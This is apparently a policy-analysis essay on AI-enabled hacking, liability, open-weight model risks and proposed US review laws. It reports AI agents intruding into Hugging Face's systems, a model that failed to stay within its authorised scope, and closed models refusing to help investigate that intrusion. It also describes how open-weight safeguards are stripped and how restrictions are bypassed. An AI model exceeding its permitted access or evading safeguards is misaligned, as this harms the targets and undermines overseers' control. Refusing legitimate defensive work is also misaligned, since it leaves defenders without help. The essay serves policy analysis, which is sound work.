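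Google had much less evidence in May 2026, when it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, which Google didn't name. Google Threat Intelligence Group had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, so it examined their code. The script had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, and a made-up severity score. The vulnerability was also a logic error, a type of flaw that language models are good at spotting and older tools tend to miss.

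Google said it had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence that AI helped to exploit it is stronger. Human researchers also find errors of logic, so a person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the script, which would have looked the same.

The Next Web also went further than Google, reporting that the criminals had used the exploit and had built it with a frontier model. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered. As for the model, Google said only that it didn't think it was Gemini, and Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) notes that nobody had identified it.

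Sometimes the evidence is much more direct. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, contains written instructions that it sends to a named version of Gemini, so there's no doubt that it uses AI or whose model it uses.

| Case | Evidence that AI was involved | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | The developer's own records | Claude |
| PROMPTSPY | Instructions to a model inside the program | Gemini |
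| The criminals' zero-day | Style of the code and type of flaw | Unknown |
| The surge in Chrome vulnerabilities | Timing, and Google's part in Glasswing | Unconfirmed |

CVE records have no standard label for AI, and finders decide whether to credit a tool, so it is hard to measure AI's contribution from these records. The last row is an example. Chrome's disclosures rose by 563%, and VulnCheck suspects that Mythos and Google's own models contributed to the rise but found no firm confirmation.

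Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* reports that Microsoft's April 2026 update was its second-largest ever, yet the company credited only one vulnerability to someone using Claude. Microsoft said the update didn't reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, which may be true, but it can't be checked from the records. Counts of AI-assisted discoveries based on credits will therefore usually be too low. They miss even more of the attackers' use of AI, because a CVE describes a flaw, not how someone built an exploit for it.

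### When lawsuits fail

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and regulation explains why tracing matters to the case for rules. Under liability, a victim can sue after being harmed, and the prospect of paying makes firms careful beforehand. A regulator sets a standard in advance and can enforce it even if nobody has been hurt. Firms know their own risks better than a regulator does, but this favours liability only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause.

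That expectation fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, as in the limited-assets example, or when the firm is likely to escape a lawsuit. Shavell wrote that a firm might escape because the harm is spread over so many people that none finds it worth suing, because the harm takes years to appear, or because the victims can't show who caused it.

The effect of poor tracing is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that victims trace the harm to the firm and win. A firm that is rich enough to pay for all the harm, but considers only its own finances, will buy a safeguard if

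r × p × q × H > cost of the safeguard

The $20 million safeguard in the earlier invented example saves society $50 million a year. The firm's own saving is $50 million × q, which exceeds $20 million only if q is above 40%. If the firm expects victims to succeed one time in four, it won't buy the safeguard, however rich it is.

Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages. With q at 25%, an award of four times the harm would restore the incentive. But for the example's $10 billion loss, that award would be $40 billion, which few firms could pay, so poor tracing also makes the limited-assets problem worse.

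### Developer, operator or user

Up to three parties could be liable for what an AI agent does: the developer that trained the model, the operator that set up the agent and gave it access to other systems, and the user who told it what to do. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and there was no outside user. In GTG-1002, the attackers were the users and had also built the system that ran the agents.

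The attackers are the guilty party in GTG-1002, but suing a foreign intelligence service is close to hopeless, which leaves Anthropic as the possible defendant. American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for somebody else's deliberate crime unless it was foreseeable. Now that Anthropic has published so many cases of misuse, any developer will find it harder to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable. With the criminals' zero-day, victims would not know which developer to sue.

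It makes sense to put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, which differs from case to case. A developer can spot a pattern across thousands of requests, while an operator knows, and can limit, which systems its agent can reach. If only developers were liable, a business would have less reason to think before giving an agent its administrator passwords, and if only users were liable, developers would have little reason to look for misuse.

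According to The Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer under federal law when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. State laws would still apply. The bill is so far only a discussion draft.

This would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody at the company seems to have intended. Courts would still have to decide how to handle offences that depend on intent, though the agents' written reasoning might help.

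The draft seems less suited to GTG-1002. Breaking into a company's systems is unlawful when a person does it, so Anthropic might have to pay for what the attackers did with Claude even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The final text should make clear whether reasonable care is a defence. One argument for strict liability is that it spares courts from judging safeguards they may not understand, but it would also make developers pay for other people's crimes. Under either rule, victims would still have to show that an AI system caused the harm and find out whose it was.

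The draft's prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* suggests protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit their models to biological testing and deal with the risks it reveals. This could work well if the tests are good. But the offer would do little to motivate a company that doesn't expect anyone to trace harm to it. Broad protection would also remove a reason to look for dangers that the tests miss, so it should cover only the risks that were tested.

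### Untraceable harm as evidence

Supporters of regulation can fairly say that if AI's part in attacks is hard to trace, lawsuits won't make developers careful, so rules must apply before harm occurs. Opponents can reply that the same difficulty leaves little evidence of any harm for the rules to prevent. Shavell's argument doesn't settle this, because it compares how well lawsuits and rules control a given risk and doesn't show that the risk is large.

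Suppose investigators have confirmed two attacks that used AI. The true number is about 20 if they trace one such attack in ten, or about four if they trace half. Nobody knows the real fraction. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that for every zero-day they can trace to AI "there are probably many more out there", according to Glitchwire. He may well be right, since Google noticed this zero-day partly because the criminals hadn't cleaned up their code. But a guess about undetected attacks is a poor basis for an expensive rule, because people could use it to justify almost anything.

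Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself or releasing a pathogen. That lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring about AI's part in human plots, given how long the anthrax inquiry took even with a known strain and a suspect flask.

The better evidence for a burdensome rule comes from tests that don't depend on catching anyone, such as exploit benchmarks and the wet-lab trial. In the meantime, lighter rules could improve the record of real attacks. They could require developers to keep the logs of accounts that their filters flag, and to give independent investigators the technical evidence when publicly accusing a state. The logging requirement should be limited to flagged accounts, because hospitals and law firms have good reasons for not wanting an AI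 company to store their conversations. It would work only when a company runs the model, since an attacker who runs one on his own computer can delete the logs.

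## Open-weight models and the limits of restricting access

Logs, filters and account bans work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and then run and alter the model without those controls. If open-weight models can do nearly everything the restricted ones can, a rule on companies like Anthropic will remove little of the risk, and the fourth premise of the case for regulation is false.

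### What publishing the weights changes

The weights are a file of numbers, about 320 billion for GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending data to the developer, and keep a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. They can also train it further for a particular job. Researchers can study what happens inside the model, which some safety work requires. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* explains that most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code secret, so researchers usually can't see what a model learned from.

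A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's restrictions.

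### How far open models lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On simulated network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

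Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates for general ability. The newest cyber figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the July figure comes from AISI.

| Date of estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General | Best available | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Best since January | 4 months |
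| July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that open models are falling behind. On AISI's own tests, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

Measuring the lag in months can also make open models look closer than they are. The average lag of four months in May corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the cyber frontier.

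The gap was widest in exploit writing. In July AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. But it completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated takeover of a company network, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

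A lag of four to seven months would have put an open model equal to Mythos between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will make as large a jump as Mythos did.

The most recent test suggests that open-weight models are at least getting close to restricted ones in network attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company, had models attack two simulated corporate systems in autumn 2026. An open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27.

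Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's model. An attacker could make between 6 and 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the restricted model. On an unmonitored network, the extra attempts could easily make up for the weaker model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* adds that limits on closed models may be less effective than their developers expected. That seems right for this kind of attack, although two simulated systems are a small sample.

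### Whether cheaper models match Mythos

Some critics doubt that Mythos was ever far ahead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, from June, Schneier (2026) called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this, because Anthropic hadn't released the data. The reader had a point, but the missing data also makes Anthropic's side of the argument hard to check.

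Aspen Digital, which argues against restricting models, gives two examples. Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. He used a harness, software that lets a model run programs, open files and remember earlier work. Both models were closed, so his result is evidence about price and technique, not open-weight models. AISLE, which sells the tool that found six more flaws in curl, claims that widely available and open models with a harness can match or beat Mythos on some open-source projects.

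In its best-known test, AISLE gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and many of them recognised the flaws. Recognising a flaw in code selected for that reason is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound files, will produce about 100 false alarms when it checks the whole program. The same model will get a perfect score if researchers show it only the faulty file.

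The test still has some value, because a harness can do part of the work of directing a model to the relevant code. A small model could go through a program file by file, as Mythos did, and read every file if the price were low enough. Somebody would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos's advantage lies in that step.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that both sides are partly right. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits much more capable models as well as big improvements in how Mozilla's engineers steered the models, ran them at scale and filtered out the noise. So the twelvefold rise in security fixes wasn't all due to Mythos. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give several models the same harness and budget, have them search programs for unknown flaws, and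 let the programs' maintainers judge the results.

Mythos had a clearer lead in exploit writing, but that lead may not have lasted long. Anthropic reports that Mythos built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and that Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could build some, but fewer. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had made working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but by then anyone could download a model that wrote working exploits, an ability for which Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

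### The case for openness

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the closed models it tried refused to analyse the evidence, because their safeguards treated the requests as dangerous. Its staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. A verified-access scheme could have prevented these refusals, but only if Hugging Face had already joined it, because companies that have just discovered an intruder don't have time to apply.

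Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States, reportedly because of a newly discovered way round the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everybody. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, and international access to Fable returned only on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models and negotiated guarantees of access among the hedges against such cutoffs.

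The concentration of access would matter even if no government interfered. CEPA observes that Anthropic is in practice behaving like a regulator by deciding who may use Mythos and how it discloses flaws, but nobody elected the company to that role. The American government has also had privileged access. The Next Web cites reports that about six Anthropic engineers were inside the National Security Agency adapting Mythos, possibly for attacks on foreign networks. People in other countries have good reason not to want the best tools limited to a few American companies and their government.

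Firms without access to Mythos are at a measurable disadvantage. A paper described by Mediafax compared 13 American firms that had the model with 267 Chinese technology firms that didn't, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the difference was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been on course to improve anyway, but even 40% is a considerable advantage.

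Open models also keep prices down. Revolut, a British financial company, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argued that people can fix flaws in open models because they can see them. This helps businesses secure their own copies, but it doesn't make a criminal's copy safer, because the criminal doesn't want to fix it.

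Open-weight models reduce dependence on powerful states but don't eliminate it. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. But customers who have already downloaded a model can keep using it, which leaves them much better off than Anthropic's foreign customers were that June.

### Marginal risk in hacking and biology

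Whether these benefits justify the danger depends on the marginal risk of open models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, Narayanan among them, proposed a test for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Many studies at the time showed that a model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine would have helped just as much. The test has six steps:

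1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that there was too little research at the time to measure the marginal risk of open models. There is now enough evidence to attempt that measurement for attackers who build exploits from published patches. Skilled people built such exploits before AI, and the main defence is to install updates quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, can also help build them, but its filters block such requests from ordinary customers. Criminals can get similar help from GLM-5.3 and remove any filters on it, so it adds a real risk. Browser makers can reduce that risk by delivering fixes sooner, but nobody can do the same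 for the abandoned refrigeration controllers. It is still unclear how many attackers could have managed without GLM-5.3 by using a stolen account or hiring an expert.

In biology, however, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, the company's closed frontier model, on practical knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI ran the tests before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), reports that other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing the weights could add some dangerous capability, but most of it was evidently already available to download.

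The wet-lab trial, in which novices could use o3, found no significant benefit from AI, and screening of DNA orders catches some of what an attacker would need. The marginal risk from novices using open models in 2025 therefore looks small. Nobody has comparable evidence about experts or about 2026 models. If the estimate is wrong, no countermeasure could protect everyone within days, as a browser update can.

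If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release passes the test, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. Regulators should therefore also compare each model with a fixed earlier baseline to see how much risk has built up.

### What a delay is worth

A developer that waits can still publish next month, whereas one that publishes can't take the model back. This makes waiting valuable even when publication looks beneficial on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 20 and a 10% chance of causing net harm of 100. Publishing at once has an expected value of

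0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose that six months of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 20 to 15. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so waiting is clearly better. But if a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model next month, the harm will happen anyway, and waiting only delays the benefits.

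A delay also gives developers time to fix flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and the blogger jyn credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme with getting software patched before similar abilities became public with GLM-5.3 Flash. But Glasswing's backlog suggests that a longer delay would do little for open-source projects unless they had more people to fix the flaws.

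In October, Lambert (2026), a supporter of openness, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerabilities in software such as PHP and GitLab. He thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't show that open models were responsible, since closed models were finding flaws at the same time.

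### Chinese models and distillation

A legal delay works only if the government can impose it on whoever would publish first. In early July 2026, six of the seven best open models were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital. Congress could stop an American company from publishing, but it has no such power over Z.ai or DeepSeek. Banning an American open model that is no better than the Chinese ones would therefore remove almost none of the risk.

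Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with American controls on encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 officials had largely dismantled the controls. Frontier AI is somewhat easier to control, because training it takes huge numbers of chips from a handful of manufacturers. Just Security therefore considers the chip supply the most promising place for governments to intervene. Export controls on chips can slow Chinese developers, which an American rule on publishing weights can't, but they have no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

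Closed models can also leak through distillation. A rival sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model on them, without obtaining the original weights. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's count, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

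These figures don't show that distillation explains all of China's success. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, yet its model came close to OpenAI's in the Vals test. Chinese companies would still have capable models if distillation stopped tomorrow. Anthropic can count only the copying it detected on its own service, so the true figure may be higher. It also competes with the companies it is accusing.

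Restricting access may still slow the copying of the most dangerous skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. A developer distilling a model can train only on the answers it receives, and the filters on public models are supposed to withhold working exploits. If so, keeping a model like Mythos from the public delays both imitators and would-be users, though evidently by months rather than years.

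### Options for open weights

Staged release is the option with the most direct precedent. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This shows that Chinese developers can exercise restraint without an American law. But two weeks is only about as long as maintainers needed to patch a single severe bug that Mythos found. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a more cautious approach, in which the company gives its strongest cyber model only to trusted defenders and expands access gradually. An open-weight developer could combine the two by giving defenders several months with a hosted version before publishing the weights.

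Filtering dangerous material out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left text about dangerous biology out of a small model's training. The model still lacked this knowledge after considerable further training on such text, and its other abilities did not noticeably decline. It could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering makes misuse harder without preventing it. Filtering works much better for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at programming picks up hacking skills anyway.

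Testing a model before its weights are published would show people what it can do before they can download it. ARI's *After Mythos* recommends that independent evaluators check a developer's safety claims before any dangerous model is released, but it concedes that a rule on individual developers can't stop abilities from spreading through research and distillation. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

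Tests of open-weight models should at least cover a version with its safeguards removed, since attackers will use that version. Zhang adds that evaluators should specify the attacker they assume, including the attacker's skills, money and time. A model that is harmless when used by a novice with a laptop may be dangerous when used by an organised group with its own servers.

Such tests can sometimes include foreign developers' models. The Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model on 23 July. They had no power to stop the release, but defenders learned about the model's capabilities before the planned publication date.

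Testing would also allow a narrower rule. The government could delay publication only when a model is substantially more dangerous than the best one already available to download, and only for as long as defenders need to make specific repairs. This rule would not affect most open models. It would apply mainly when an American or European developer was about to release an open model more capable than any before it, which is when r is highest.

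Procurement bans, the approach behind proposals such as the China FIREWALL Act, keep public bodies from buying or using certain foreign models. They make sense if officials might send secrets to a Chinese company's servers or rely on a model with hidden flaws. Running the weights on a government computer keeps the secrets off those servers but doesn't remove the flaws. The bans do little to stop attackers, who will ignore them. In mid-July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a broader ban on Chinese open models. If such a ban had applied to private companies a few weeks earlier, Hugging Face would have had to investigate OpenAI's agents without the model it relied on.

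## Voluntary review in the United States and the bills to make it compulsory

A rule that delays only the most dangerous models requires someone to identify them. American developers have mostly done this themselves. They publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Since 2024, federal testers have also examined some models before release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A June 2026 executive order set up a more formal voluntary review, and Congress is considering whether to make review compulsory.

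### What the companies promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In hacking, a High model could automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical one could find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems without human help. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

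OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing Astra two days later. The release didn't break OpenAI's framework, under which a Critical model needs safeguards but doesn't have to be cancelled. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards.

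Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

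The reasoning behind both clauses is respectable, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. In an invented example, two equal rivals each value a month of extra testing at 3, and a company that pauses alone loses business worth 5 to the other. Neither will pause alone, and if one did, the other would gain more by carrying on (5) than by pausing too (3). A rule that stops both leaves each better off by 3.

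Real companies are less calculating than this. Six weeks after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced Mythos but still withheld it from the public. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So self-regulation does lead to some costly restraint, but outsiders can't rely on a company's commitment, because the company can rewrite it when it starts to hurt the business.

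In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same access.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It followed a stricter draft, which would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump walked away from that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days. The review works like this:

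1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides what result makes something a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
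4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for defining covered models, but the benchmarks are secret, so outsiders may never learn what the threshold is.

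In the order's third step, the 30 days come before the model's release to partners, such as the power companies and banks that would use it to repair their systems. The government therefore gets the model before these partners do, and the public may have to wait much longer. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) instead described the 30 days as coming before release to the public.

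The order also treats a model as "covered" only if it is good at hacking, so a model that could help a trained virologist build a weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

A separate part of the order creates a vulnerability clearinghouse under the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and any companies that volunteer. It is supposed to coordinate scans to avoid duplicated work, check that the flaws are real, and decide which patches to distribute first. Project Glasswing's backlog suggests this is badly needed. But the order directs officials to seek grant money for tools that detect vulnerabilities, although the shortage is of people to fix them.

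### How voluntary the review is

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" and stresses how much official machinery it sets up. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable, which showed why a company might hesitate to refuse. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls directly on the weights of AI models. The government has ruled out requiring a licence to release a model, but it can still require one for foreign users.

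This combination gives the public the drawbacks of both approaches. Developers can skip the review without penalty, and those that cooperate have no assurance that another department won't act against them on different grounds a week later.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor would be an improvement on companies assessing themselves, but a company that dropped its own published promise in February could presumably abandon this commitment too.

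### The two bills compared

The American AI Security Act would turn the order's voluntary review into a condition of release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead rely on continuous inspection and a power to stop a model in an emergency, with no approval step.

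The details of Gottheimer's bill below come from MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The details of the other bill come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the model | The NSA | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses |
| When | Before first release, and again after substantial changes | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
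| Dangers covered | Serious cyber threats; help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Time limit | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | None, because release doesn't wait for the verifier |
| Effect on release | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations first | The developer publishes its risk assessments at or before release |
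| If officials are late | The developer may release the model | Not applicable |

The FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, defined as those that have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Such a developer must hire a verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The verifier assesses how the developer uses models internally as well as what it sells. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

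Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a company would have to report near misses like OpenAI's in May and June. Regulators should settle this early, because reports of near misses would help other laboratories most.

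The Secretary's emergency power is the strongest part of the bill. A provisional order can suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding. Anyone who ignores an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to ten years in prison. The developer gets a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, but the developer can't go to court until the order is final, except to bring constitutional claims.

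This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a small but material chance of disaster that exists today would be enough to trigger the power. Courts would probably require something more urgent, but Congress could easily write that requirement into the bill.

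The verifiers' standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings benefits of $50 billion a year and an expected loss of $1 billion from disasters would pass, even if a further safeguard costing $10 million would halve the expected loss. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the standard allows. A better standard would require every extra safeguard that is worth its cost.

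The bill explicitly addresses marginal risk. It disregards information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, not counting other AI models. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a Chinese open-weight model also provides it. This prevents a race to the bottom in which developers use each release to justify the next. But it could also lead officials to restrict an American model when attackers have an equally good substitute, in which case r would be close to zero.

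The two bills also identify dangerous models differently. One uses computing power, which is easy to measure but misses small models with dangerous specialties, such as the tools that designed the phages. Senator Mark Warner's July proposal (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This criterion measures danger more directly, but a developer may not know whether a model is covered until someone tests it.

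### Mythos Preview under each regime

In April 2026, no law required Anthropic to pass a review, and the company gave Mythos to its partners on 7 April, the day it announced the model.

Under the executive order, Anthropic could have done the same by not taking part. If it had taken part and handed the finished model to the government on 7 April, Glasswing could have started as late as 7 May. Officials would also have had a say in choosing the partners.

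The American AI Security Act might have delayed Glasswing until 7 May, or until 6 June if the NSA needed its extension. This depends on whether giving about 50 partners access to a model counts as releasing or deploying it. If it doesn't, the NSA would have had nothing to review, since Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the public.

The FRONTIER Act would have let Glasswing start on time. Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but could send the report privately to the Commerce Department if security requires the deployment to be confidential. This exception fits Glasswing well because its partners worked under confidentiality agreements. A verifier would already have been examining Anthropic's safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could also have ordered that the model be kept from the public but remain available to defenders, because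 the bill allows restrictions on particular people and means of access.

A month's delay would have taken up a significant part of the head start that Mythos gave defenders. AISI's estimates imply that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos after about four to seven months, so a 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and a 60-day wait twice as much. Developers can avoid some of this by letting government testing overlap with their own, which seems to be the plan under the order. But when a model goes only to defenders, any remaining delay holds back defenders rather than attackers. A compulsory review should therefore let vetted defenders use the model while the NSA examines it.

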